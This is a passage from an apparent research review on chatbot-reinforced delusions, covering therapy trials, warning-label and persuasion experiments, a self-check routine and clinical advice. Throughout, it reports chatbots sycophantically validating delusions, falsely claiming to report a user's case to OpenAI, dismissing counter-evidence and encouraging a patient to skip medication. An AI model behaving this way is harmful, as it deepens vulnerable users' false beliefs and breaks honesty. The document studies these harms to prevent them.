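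So far, the evidence for apps comes mostly from small studies without control groups and from SlowMo, where patients also saw a psychologist. None tested an app on people whose delusions grew during chatbot use.

### Which parts would work against a chatbot

Several of the trials included a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's benefit goes together with a change in another measure. The table shows the estimates for the three largest trials of these London and Oxford programmes. The first two columns concern paranoia and the last concerns conviction.

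| What changed | Maudsley programme | SlowMo, 24 weeks | Feeling Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting that one may be mistaken | 39% | about 56% | 94% |
| Jumping to conclusions | 0–6% | hardly changed | 1% |
| Worry | not tested | about 56% | 27% |
| Feeling vulnerable | not tested | not tested | 98% |

The percentages in a column can add up to more than 100 because the researchers tested each factor separately, and the factors overlap. Someone who feels less vulnerable will probably worry less too.

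Slowing down seems to matter least. In the Feeling Safe trial, the befriending group ended up less hasty than the Feeling Safe group but had stronger delusions. *Metacognition-augmented cognitive remediation training reduces jumping to conclusions and overconfidence* (Moritz, Thoering and colleagues, 2015) tested an online course that advised people with schizophrenia to take more time or be less sure when they gave a hasty or overconfident wrong answer to a puzzle. Three months after the course, they jumped to conclusions less and were less overconfident, but their symptoms were no better than those of people who had done the ordinary puzzles. Many had mild symptoms to begin with, which left little room for improvement. Even so, learning about a bias and correcting it on puzzles may not be enough to weaken a delusion.

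Accepting that one may be mistaken looks far more important, but its role is probably smaller than the figures suggest. A person who becomes less sure of a delusion will almost automatically rate the possibility of being mistaken higher. Still, the two questions are not identical. Garety and colleagues cite a study in which a quarter of the 110 patients who were 100% convinced of their delusion also said they might be mistaken. Such people may still be willing to try an experiment, which is another reason to doubt that complete conviction makes a delusion irreversible.

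Worry is a promising target because a therapist can reduce it without discussing whether the delusion is true. *Targeting Recovery in Persistent Persecutory Delusions* describes a trial with 150 patients in which six sessions on worry reduced both worry and delusions by 0.5. This could help someone who asks a chatbot every night whether the neighbours are watching, but it would be less useful to someone delighted with a supposed discovery.

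The findings on feeling safer may not apply to chatbot users, because nearly all the patients studied had persecutory delusions, whereas the reported chatbot cases often involve grandiose ones. Only 13 of the 101 people in the Maudsley experiment had a grandiose delusion. Learning that he is safe might help a man with a persecutory delusion, and learning that people value him regardless might similarly help a man who believes he has made a historic breakthrough. No trial has tested this in chatbot users.

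If a chatbot is the person's main source of evidence, pausing to think or looking for other explanations may only send them back to the chatbot. Even a behavioural experiment can fail if the chatbot chooses the test, carries it out or interprets the result. In the prime number example, the chatbot could have picked numbers on which the formula happened to work, or described 11 out of 20 as strong early evidence.

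The experiment was informative because its score depended on whether the formula worked, unlike the chatbot's praise. The patient who asked a neighbour about the woman on the estate also got useful evidence, since the neighbour knew something about the woman and had no reason to agree with the suspicion.

Besides using evidence from outside the conversation, the person should write down a prediction before looking at that evidence, and rate their conviction again before telling the chatbot the result. The Danish man could have tested his method of predicting the stock market without risking money by writing down 20 predictions and comparing them a month later with the actual prices and with 20 coin tosses.

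Some beliefs don't allow such a test. Allan Brooks took certain signals as messages from his future self, and it is hard to think of a result that would rule this out. A therapist could still test a more specific claim that supports the belief, such as that the next signal will contain a fact Brooks could not otherwise know. Other beliefs, such as Brooks's belief that he could not die, are too dangerous to test directly. The therapist would have to work on the worry, isolation or lost sleep that accompany such a belief, and on how much time the person spends discussing it with the chatbot.

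## Training and warnings for users

Most heavy chatbot users have no therapist to help them test a belief. They need something they can use alone, such as a short course, a warning in the chat window or a set of checks to run when an idea starts to feel certain.

### Training for people without a diagnosis

Few researchers have tried metacognitive training on people who have unusual beliefs but no psychotic disorder, and none appear to have tried it on people whose beliefs a chatbot had strengthened. Researchers have measured thinking biases in delusion-prone volunteers and people at high risk of psychosis, but they seem to have tried much less often to change those biases.

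The closest evidence on self-help comes from patients. Moritz and colleagues tested an online puzzle course with 90 people with schizophrenia. The results suggest that people can learn online to be less hasty and overconfident, which would keep a course cheap, but the training brought no extra improvement in symptoms. Users without a diagnosis may also have less to gain, since patients who already questioned their beliefs a fair amount hardly improved with training.

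People can believe conspiracy theories without having a diagnosis, but the experiments on these beliefs described earlier didn't teach participants to reason differently. Instead, a chatbot argued for or against a theory. The case for training ordinary users therefore rests mostly on results from patients, many of whom had been ill for years, and on experiments with much lighter interventions.

### Labels that warn of flattery

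The simplest measure is a label in the chat window. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to resolve it than people who used a less flattering one. Some of the same researchers then tested whether a label could prevent this.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label, and the others saw one of three labels above the chat throughout the eight-turn conversation.

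Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how right they had been in the conflict, and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table gives effect sizes compared with no label. Only the effects on trust and returning to the chatbot are statistically significant.

| Label | Moral trust in the chatbot | Likelihood of returning to it | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair |
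|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is AI, not human | no clear change | no clear change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It may validate you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus a warning of harm to relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The plain label had no detectable effect on any outcome, presumably because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that recent legislation on social uses of AI focuses on this kind of label. They cite California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, and a New York bill on AI companions for minors as measures that rely on warnings to help users resist a chatbot's influence.

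A label saying that a chatbot is an AI could help someone who thinks a person is typing the replies, but it is unlikely to help with most chatbot-reinforced delusions. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm collected by a support group, 95 from users and 90 from people close to them. Of the 102 accounts that described delusions, 47 included a belief that the AI was conscious. Someone who believes this already knows that the chatbot is an AI, so the label doesn't contradict the delusion.

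The two more detailed labels made people trust the chatbot less, but those people felt about as right as anyone else. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give a false sense of protection. However, their study may have missed a worthwhile effect. They had decided beforehand that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15, and the confidence intervals for both detailed labels include reductions of about 0.2 in how right people felt. The estimated reductions of 0.08 and 0.09 are also not much smaller than the significant fall of 0.11 in how objective the chatbot seemed.

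Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show what share of the flattery's effect a label removed. If the flattery had raised people's sense of being right by 0.2 standard deviations, a reduction of 0.09 would have cancelled almost half of that increase. If the increase had been 0.6, the same reduction would have cancelled only 15% of it.

### A warning against persuasion

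A warning had a clearer effect when the chatbot was trying to change people's minds. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants rated their political views, talked to a chatbot instructed to change them, and rated them again. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed whether to allow denser housing. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether the country needs more emphasis on traditional family ties.

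Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may present only one side of an issue, and that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate.

Without the warning, people's answers moved an average of 8.4 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this movement by 48%, or only about 2 points in absolute terms. The 2 points aren't 48% of 8.4 because the researchers calculated the percentage separately for each topic and their two experiments varied widely in how far people moved. The warning didn't significantly reduce participants' trust in generative AI overall, which fell by less than 1 point in 100.

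The 48% may be too low. The chatbot argued against the participant's starting view unless that view was near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time, even if nobody has argued with them. Some of the 8.4 points may therefore not be persuasion, in which case the warning removed more than half of the real effect. The 48% could also be too high, because participants gave their second answers straight after the conversation, and people who have just read a warning about manipulation may not want to admit that a chatbot changed their mind.

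### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that a persuader opposes the user's view and a sycophant shares it. A user who dismisses a persuader's arguments can keep her original view. If she dismisses a sycophant's praise, she loses some support for her view but still has her own reasons for it. Most people probably come to a quarrel fairly sure that they are right. A label that cancelled the flattery would still leave them fairly sure, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how sure they were only once, after the chat.

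A study of political discussions supports this explanation. Marvel and Ju (2026), whom Ibrahim and colleagues cite, found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes. Orchinik and Rand's participants also discussed politics, so the difference between politics and personal conflicts can't fully account for the contrast.

Flattery may also influence people's behaviour even when they recognise it as insincere, as it did in marketing research cited by Ibrahim and colleagues. In their own experiment, the labels didn't weaken participants' feeling that the chatbot understood and cared about them. That feeling could have kept participants sure they were right, but the researchers did not test this.

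They also suggest that people may not apply a general warning to themselves. People often accept that a bias influences others but doubt that it influences them, which psychologists call the third-person effect. This explains the contrast less well, because people could just as easily have thought that only others fall for a persuasive chatbot, yet the warning about persuasion worked. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand also told some participants exactly which opinion the chatbot would push. This more personal warning worked no better than the general one.

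Learning a little about chatbots might harm users by making them feel they understand the technology better than they do. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this possibility and cite Puppart and Aru (2025), who found that a short AI-literacy lesson didn't stop people from relying too much on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. Someone who has just had a lesson on sycophancy may assume they would notice it.

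Researchers could separate these explanations by showing everyone the same warning and randomly assigning the chatbot to agree or disagree with each person. Until then, the persuasion result is a poor guide to delusional spirals, in which the chatbot agrees with the user. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, knowing about sycophancy made delusional spirals rarer but did not eliminate them, even though the simulated user applied that knowledge to every reply and got no pleasure from the praise.

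### Practice instead of information

Inoculation theory offers another reason why labels and short lessons may fail. The psychologist William McGuire developed it in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. According to the theory, people resist an argument better if they have first met a weakened version of it, seen that their view is open to attack and worked out a reply. In McGuire's experiments, this protected people better than giving them more reasons for what they already believed.

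Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, applies inoculation theory to AI courses and argues that students whom a chatbot has fooled are better protected than those who have only heard that chatbots make mistakes. Students in these courses practise deciding whether to accept an answer, check it or take it to a human expert, starting with tasks where a mistake does little harm. Many begin by trusting the AI too much, become frustrated when it fails, and end up trusting it for some tasks but not others. These are informal classroom observations, and Komissarov acknowledges that nobody has tested inoculation against distortion by AI.

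The evidence from research on misinformation is stronger. Komissarov describes a campaign that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating and false choices, to about 5.4 million YouTube users. The campaign cost about five cents a view, and viewers became better at identifying manipulative content. Players of the game *Bad News* write misleading posts themselves, which seems to build more resistance than watching examples does.

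Even a weak effect could be worthwhile at that price. Suppose again that one heavy user in 1,000 develops a delusion each year, and that a video prevents one in 100 of those cases. Showing it to 100,000 heavy users would prevent one case for about $5,000.

But the YouTube study measured whether viewers could recognise manipulation. In the label experiment, people who came to see the chatbot as less trustworthy still felt about as sure that they were right as before. Researchers would have to show that a course makes people less sure of false ideas, since spotting flattery may not be enough.

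Inoculation could also backfire, because McGuire's method protects an existing belief from attack. If a chatbot supports a user's false belief, this protection would help the user resist friends and experts who argue against it. Trainers would need to inoculate people against flattery as a technique rather than protect particular beliefs.

Flattery also rarely produces the quick, obvious failures that Komissarov's students learn from, such as finding out that a reference they handed in was invented. A user whose theory a chatbot has praised may hear nothing to the contrary for months. Komissarov notes that in the study of real conversations behind *Who's in Charge?*, users gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential to distort their judgement. A user's satisfaction with a chat is therefore no sign that it was reliable.

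A trainer can deliberately create the missing failure. In the exercise proposed earlier, a chatbot secretly supports each participant's guess about a painting before the trainer reveals the real title. A user could do something similar alone in a few minutes by telling one chat that remote work is clearly better for young employees and a second chat that it is clearly worse. If both chats praise her insight, she has experienced sycophancy herself, which might overcome the feeling that it only happens to others. If the chatbot pushes back both times, she may end up trusting it too much, so a course should prepare an example that reliably produces sycophancy.

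### A routine for checking a belief alone

Someone who suspects that a chatbot has made them too sure of an idea could try four steps:

1. Write down the idea, how sure you are of it from 0 to 100%, and a result that would make you less sure.
2. Open a chat with no access to your earlier conversations. Describe the idea as someone else's, and ask for the best case for it, the best case against it and a way to check each objection.
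3. Take the strongest objection to a person who understands the subject or knows you well.
4. Stop discussing the idea with any chatbot for several days, then rate your conviction again.

Nobody has tested the whole routine, and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

Therapists already use the first step, writing down how strongly a person holds a belief, but there seems to be no research on whether it helps chatbot users. Micky Small's story, in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, suggests why it might. ChatGPT told Small, a writer in Los Angeles, that her soulmate would meet her on a beach at sunset. Nobody came, but she kept believing. About a month later, ChatGPT sent her to a bookshop an hour and a half from her home, and when nobody came there either, her spiral ended. If she had written beforehand that a missed meeting would make her much less sure, the first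 one might have ended it. This is speculation about one person, but her case does show that a failed prediction can end a spiral that a chatbot is still encouraging.

The second step has more support. Several people tried and failed to check their beliefs with the chatbot that had encouraged them. Small asked ChatGPT whether her soulmate was real, and it insisted that the soulmate was. Chad Nicholls, who spent six months on a therapy chatbot that ChatGPT had encouraged him to build, repeatedly asked whether the project was real and got the answer "Oh yeah, absolutely." Adler found that when Allan Brooks doubted that ChatGPT was really reporting his case to OpenAI, the chatbot insisted that it was. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study of chat logs brought articles and friends' accounts as evidence against the delusion, and the chatbot dismissed them.

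A different chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks. According to a New York Times article excerpted by Longreads, this was because Gemini received the whole fantastic story in the first message, whereas ChatGPT had built it up with Brooks over many prompts.

Experiments on chat history support the same conclusion. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues gave AI models excerpts from real delusional conversations and varied how many earlier messages the models could see. For GPT-5.4, every extra 100 messages raised the share of replies with delusional content by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for delusional content in the chatbot's earlier messages. When the models could see up to 20 messages, 15.6% of their replies had delusional content.

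Starting a new conversation may matter more than which company's chatbot a user chooses. When Gemini 2.5 Pro continued delusional conversations in the same tests, about 60% of its replies endorsed the delusion, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. Yet a Gemini model, possibly the same one, freed Brooks from his delusion when he presented his story to it for the first time. The tests deliberately used conversations in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary use.

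Opening a new chat may not be enough to escape the influence of earlier ones. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past conversations. Small believes this change set off her spiral and many other people's. *DelusionEval* did not test such memory features. John Torous, the Harvard psychiatrist, advises resetting the chatbot's memory to make its replies less personal. Using another company's chatbot, where the user has no account history, would be safer still.

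The wording of a prompt also affects how sycophantic the reply is. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models were more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions, especially when the statements expressed more certainty or were written in the first person. Turning a statement into a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. A user with a supposed discovery may therefore get a less sycophantic reply by asking "Does this formula identify prime numbers?" than by writing "I'm certain I've found a formula for prime numbers." The experiments measured the models' replies and did not test whether users became less sure of false ideas.

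A chatbot told to argue against an idea will do so whether the idea is true or false, so its disagreement is no better evidence than another chatbot's praise. The useful part of its answer is an objection the user can check, such as a number for which the formula fails. The second step is therefore to ask for both sides and for ways to check them.

The third step depends heavily on who the other person is. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such spirals. They had often started with practical tasks and came to treat the chatbot as an intellectual authority. Some were open to outside opinions, since they contacted others about their work or tried to patent it. But *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, a poster on the same interviews, lists the rejection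 of concerns from family and others among its findings. Mehta and colleagues also note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective.

People may accept other people's stories more easily than direct challenges to their own beliefs. Nicholls saw a television report about Brooks and recognised his own experience in it. The report didn't directly challenge Nicholls's beliefs or mention the therapy chatbot. Metacognitive training is similarly indirect. But Nicholls's project had kept failing whenever he tested it, so he may have been ready to doubt it anyway.

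Members of support groups tell many such stories. Brooks helped to found one of these groups, the Human Line, which had around 200 members in January 2026, according to the American public radio station WAER (2026). They include people recovering from spirals, and relatives and friends of people who had them. Members value the company of others who don't think they are crazy, but no study has measured whether joining shortens a spiral or prevents another.

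Waiting, the last step, has the weakest support. Torous suggests taking a break when a chatbot begins to seem sentient, but this expert advice is untested. A break should at least give the user time to sleep. During the project, Nicholls often stayed up until two in the morning and was back at the computer by six. Waiting probably helps only if the user also stops talking to the chatbot, since Small kept her belief for about a month after the missed meeting on the beach while ChatGPT continued to encourage it.

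### When the user no longer doubts

Every step of the routine requires the user to suspect that something may be wrong. Morrin and colleagues recorded a loss of insight in 60% of the accounts from relatives, partners and friends, but in only 22% of users' own accounts. Those close to users may have reported more severe cases, or users may not have noticed how much insight they had lost. If the second explanation is partly right, many of the people who most need the routine will see no reason to start it.

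Doubt can come and go, which leaves some opportunities to question a false belief. Small had sceptical moments throughout her spiral but took her questions to ChatGPT. A user who had already practised the routine might take them elsewhere. People should therefore learn it while they are well and apply it to small claims first, so that using it doesn't feel like admitting to an illness.

Users could also ask a friend in advance to step in. The two might agree on who the friend should call and on warning signs, such as lost sleep, secrecy, large expenses or a growing belief that the chatbot is alive. The agreement still works when the user sees no problem, as long as the two are still in touch. That condition is a real weakness, because 57% of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied mention social isolation. Eugene Torres, for example, cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice.

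Taking the chatbot away may not help at this stage either. Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, a report on a peer-support group, quotes someone describing people so deep in a delusion that they "don't need ChatGPT anymore" and see the delusion confirmed everywhere.

These recovery stories come mostly from people who recovered well enough to join a support group and talk about it. Only eight of the 185 accounts mention recovery, while 30 describe ongoing symptoms. The support group didn't ask everyone about recovery, so these figures don't give a recovery rate, but they are a reason not to expect most spirals to end as Small's did. Four accounts describe a death by suicide. Someone who talks about suicide or has hardly slept for days needs urgent medical help, and trying a self-help routine first could dangerously delay it.

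## What clinicians can do about a patient's chatbot use

No trial has tested a treatment for chatbot-reinforced delusions, and no treatment trial or specialist clinic appears to have opened in 2026. According to UCSF (2026), psychiatrists there and researchers at Stanford University planned to start an observational study that year, comparing patients' chat logs with their medical histories and treatment records and hoping to find signs that someone is entering a crisis. For now, clinicians have a few case reports and a good deal of expert advice.

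Metacognitive training could still be part of a patient's care, but it would have to come late. A clinician would first ask about chatbot use, judge the risk, treat the episode and agree on limits with the patient. The two of them would then look through the patient's chatbot conversations for the thinking habits that the training covers. Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole.

### Asking about chatbot use

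Patients often mention a chatbot without saying what they talk to it about. The Danish man brought up ChatGPT in the emergency department, and nobody asked him more about it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review of patients' AI use, treats these undiscussed conversations as missing clinical evidence, because they may show how a delusion grew.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man in a first-episode psychosis programme who had barely improved after six weeks on an antipsychotic. A peer-support worker he got on well with learned that he spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot had agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses.

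Shaddy Saba of New York University, who co-wrote a *JAMA Psychiatry* paper on the subject, compares asking about AI to asking about alcohol or drugs. In InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises*, he recommends asking without judgement. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA) suggests five topics, which are the first five rows of this table. The last row comes from the case reports, and the wording of the questions is illustrative.

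| Topic | A possible question | What the answer may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Dose and pattern | How long do you talk to it, and how late at night? | Lost sleep, which can help bring on an episode |
| Content | Which subject do you keep coming back to? | An idea that is becoming fixed |
| Function | What do you get from it, and how do you feel afterwards? | A need that something else would have to meet |
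| Substitution | Who did you talk to about this before? | Lost contact with people who might disagree |
| The chatbot | Which one is it, and does it remember earlier chats? | Whether a new chat would really be a fresh start |
| Treatment | Has it ever advised you about your medication? | A reason why the medication seems not to work |

Patients are more likely to answer questions about their chatbot use if they don't expect an argument. Julia Sheffield, of the Vanderbilt team, suggests in Psychiatric News that validating patients' experience may help them start relying on clinicians and family, instead of AI, to make sense of what is happening. Clinicians can do this with non-collusive empathy, acknowledging a person's distress without agreeing with the delusion behind it. For example, a clinician might say that it must be exhausting to feel watched all day, without saying that anyone is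 watching.

Sheffield's advice is expert opinion, because the Vanderbilt study counted cases and did not compare ways of talking to patients. The Feeling Safe trial gives the advice weak, indirect support, since conviction also fell among the patients who received only befriending.

Many patients already bring up AI in therapy. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that over three quarters of the more than 1,200 American psychologists surveyed had patients who discussed it. The survey can't show how many patients didn't mention their AI use, and those patients may include the ones with the most reason to hide it.

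### Judging risk and treating the episode

Before discussing thinking habits, the clinician needs to know whether the patient is suicidal, plans to act on the delusion, has stopped sleeping, uses drugs or has stopped taking medication.

Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a British man in his thirties for whom several of these were urgent. He had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. He believed his brain had been rewired and perfected. When the emergency department prescribed the antipsychotic olanzapine, he refused it, citing advice from ChatGPT. The doctors judged that he lacked the capacity to decide about admission and detained him under the Mental Health Act.

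The case report "You're Not Crazy", by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), shows most clearly the limits of training alone. Ms. A was a 26-year-old medical professional who took an antidepressant and a stimulant for ADHD. She had worked with language models and understood how they function. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned that it could not replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. After another sleepless night, she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could talk to her brother.

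Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and gave her antipsychotics. Her delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She started using ChatGPT again, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and told it to give her therapy. Three months later, after losing sleep while traveling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital for three days and recovered on the same antipsychotic.

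Ms. A already knew most of what a lesson on how chatbots work would have taught her. By the second episode, ChatGPT was also using a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues note that her delusions that time arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. The change of medication, the lost sleep and the renewed heavy use all came within three months, so it is unclear which caused the relapse. But a course that dealt only with her reasoning would have changed none of them. She might have gained more from a written plan to call her psychiatrist after a single night without sleep.

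### Agreeing on limits

Ragy Girgis, the Columbia psychiatrist, who specialises in the early stages of psychosis, considers cutting down or stopping chatbot use the most direct treatment. In the National Academy of Medicine interview, Girgis says that asking the person to cut down "should be adequate", with other treatments added as needed. No trial has tested this advice, and Ms. A's second episode suggests that it would not always be enough.

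In the journal editorial *Chatbot psychosis*, Kumari and Otermans (2026) prefer harm reduction. They argue that restriction or alarm is unlikely to work when chatbots are already part of everyday life, and that education about what chatbots can't do should play a key role. They are writing about users in general, so their argument need not conflict with Girgis's advice for patients who are becoming ill. The American Psychological Association's June 2026 guide takes a similar approach. According to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026), patients should check a chatbot's advice and limit their use so that it doesn't crowd out sleep, work or other people.

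The case reports suggest that the right limit depends on how ill the patient is. The British man's hospital care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Shah and Morrin acknowledge that this restricted his right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights. They defend the ban on the grounds that he lacked the capacity to decide about his chatbot use and that it was temporary and regularly reviewed. Once he was better, the restriction continued with his consent.

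Noah's user, who was living at home, helped to write his own plan. He agreed to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use it only for brief supervised tasks. His main support would come from a group for people with social anxiety. The team told him they were worried that Noah's advice about medication had put his health at risk, but they never debated whether Noah was right. In four weekly 45-minute sessions, they explained that chatbots are sycophantic and not sentient. Over about three months, he became less convinced of his delusions and said that the chatbot had misled him.

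This is the closest published example of an adapted treatment, but we can't tell from it whether the sessions worked. The team had also switched him from tablets to injections, which he couldn't skip from day to day, and Palaniyappan and Krishnadas report that his stability closely tracked whether he accepted the injections. The British man's improvement is equally hard to explain, because he was sleeping again, had stopped using drugs and took olanzapine for part of the time.

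Deleting the chat history removes material that could be used in later metacognitive training. Before deleting it, the patient could export a copy for the clinician to keep, ideally where the patient can't open it alone. The copy may contain intimate details about other people, so the patient and clinician should agree on who may read it and when the clinician will destroy it.

### Reading a transcript together

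*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that clinicians consider reviewing chat excerpts with patients to see how the chatbot reinforced a belief. The psychiatrists who treated Ms. A and the British man read their conversations to understand the cases, not as therapy. The closest tested practice is MCT+, which applies general lessons about thinking to the patient's own beliefs.

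Clinicians can rarely read a patient's entire chatbot history. At 250 words a minute, the million words of Allan Brooks's conversation would take about 67 hours. A clinician could instead choose three or four short passages, such as the first mention of the false idea and the point where the patient became sure of it. Clinician and patient would then look for agreement from the chatbot, missing alternative explanations and unsupported claims.

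In an invented example, a woman is recovering from a delusion that her employer was warning her through the timing of emails. In a printed excerpt of her chat, she tells the chatbot that three emails arrived at exactly 9:14 that week and that this can't be a coincidence. The chatbot praises her for spotting what others would miss. It adds that the matching times point to a deliberate signal, and that 914 may stand for 14 September, the day she started the job.

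The clinician asks the patient to underline every place where the chatbot agrees with her. She underlines the praise, then notices that her own message had already ruled out coincidence, and says she didn't really ask the chatbot anything.

Next, the clinician asks what else could explain the times. The patient remembers that the staff newsletter goes out automatically each morning, and wonders how often three emails would arrive at the same minute of the day by chance. She receives about 200 emails in a working week, spread over the 540 minutes of a nine-hour day. There are 1,313,400 ways to pick three emails out of 200, and the chance that a given three share the same minute is 1 in 540², or 1 in 291,600. She should expect four or five such matches a week.

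Finally, the clinician asks how the chatbot could have known that the signal was deliberate. The patient says it had never seen the emails. She is puzzled that it knew the start date until she finds the date in one of her own earlier messages. She is now 25% sure that the emails were a warning, down from 40% before the session. The clinician does not press her further and suggests that she look up who sent the three emails.

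Real transcripts contain similar material. When the British man asked ChatGPT what mania was, it replied that mania usually brings a loss of insight, and treated his question as a sign of strength. But people can ask about mania while they are manic, as he did. When he asked whether its answers were correct, it assured him that they were, basing this partly on what he had told it.

A fair reading should also include the chatbot's better advice. ChatGPT told the same man to get enough sleep and not leave his job without a plan, just as it had warned Ms. A about its limits. Patients could look for such warnings and ask why they passed over them, which would train them to notice evidence against a belief. The British man later wrote that he had put the same prompt into a different language model, which suggested he speak to a doctor or other health professional. The difference made him think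 about safeguards.

Hudon and Stip come closest to proposing a programme of such training in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (2025). Their "environmental cognitive remediation" would teach people to tell human from algorithmic communication, notice when a message is persuasive or seems to be about them, and re-engage with the physical world. It could include group metacognitive training, a gradual return to offline activities, and routines for healthier use of technology.

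This training is still an outline, without session plans, and has not been tried with patients. Learning to tell humans from algorithms would not have helped Ms. A much, since she knew she was talking to a chatbot. The group sessions and offline activities look more promising because they put patients back in contact with people who can disagree with them. Shah and Morrin call for research on whether teaching patients to judge AI output critically can limit the reinforcement of delusions.

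### When to begin

Severe illness is a poor time to review chatbot transcripts with a patient. Metacognitive training's developers advise against the group version for patients who are too sure of a delusion to discuss anything, and such a patient might take a transcript as further proof. Waiting until full recovery would be safer, but the session might then teach the patient only what they have already realised.

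Early recovery seems the best compromise, but insight can come and go. After about two weeks in hospital, the British man could describe his episode as a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". When he entered a private unit soon afterwards, staff found his mood raised and his insight poor again. A clinician should therefore judge by the patient's present state rather than the number of weeks since admission. Reasonable conditions would be that the patient is sleeping normally, can consider another explanation for a few minutes without becoming upset, and wants to look at the conversation.

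Rereading the chats with a clinician could revive the false belief, and nobody has measured how often this happens. The messages were persuasive the first time, and they use the patient's name and contain praise and answers to the patient's doubts. Losing a flattering belief can also be painful. But patients may reread their chats anyway, alone, with nobody to point out what is missing.

Some precautions are easy to take. The clinician could begin with an invented transcript and move to the patient's own only if that goes well. A printed transcript is better than one on a screen because the patient can't type a reply. Patients should rate their conviction and distress before the session, after it and again the next day, and the clinician should stop using transcripts if either rating rises and stays up.

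### Families, and people with no clinician

Relatives often notice the problem first. The British man's partner and a friend took him to hospital, and his family limited his access to a laptop. Girgis recommends that family or friends watch for too much time with the chatbot and trouble at work, at school or in relationships. Hudon and Stip add secrecy, compulsive checking, lost sleep and a feeling of special communication with the system. None of these signs has been properly tested as a predictor, and many harmless enthusiasms look similar.

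Relatives can also tell the clinician when the idea first appeared, which a chat log may not show. But they can easily end up arguing against the chatbot. The British man later recalled ignoring all advice from his family, friends and doctors as his attachment grew. Secretly reading the chats of someone who already feels watched could make things worse. Patients and relatives could agree in advance on what relatives may check, as suggested earlier for a user and a friend. Hamilton Morrin and co-authors propose that patients who use AI and have had a psychotic episode write a "digital safety plan" with their clinical team (reported in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025).

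Many users have no clinical team. In Morrin and colleagues' study, 95 users described their own experience to the support group. Only eight reported a diagnosed psychotic disorder, so psychosis services would probably not have known most of the others, but 52 had some psychiatric diagnosis. If these volunteers are at all typical, family doctors and therapists who treat depression or anxiety could reach more people at risk than psychosis specialists. *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a clinical guide for primary care and psychiatry, advises clinicians to start by asking what need the patient wants the chatbot to meet.

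Others will never raise the subject with a professional. Kumari and Otermans suggest that younger adults may be more inclined to turn to a chatbot when lonely or stressed, and less inclined to approach family, friends or mental health services. While a delusion is still forming, some of them may mention it only to the chatbot.

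## Whether the assistant can do the work itself

When someone confides a growing delusion only to a chatbot, no one else can respond. To help, the chatbot would have to recognise the delusion and avoid feeding it, then help the user question it, as a therapist or trainer would. Researchers have tested several times whether language models recognise delusions and avoid feeding them, mostly with simulated users or replayed conversations. Nobody appears to have tested, with people who have delusions, whether a chatbot can help them question those beliefs.

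### Recognising a delusion without feeding it

Early results were poor. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso et al., 2025) tested eight leading models on 16 scripted conversations in which a user drifts into a delusion and then asks for help acting on it. The models suggested professional or social support in only about a third of the replies that called for it. They did worse when the user hinted at a delusion or a harmful plan than when the user stated it openly.

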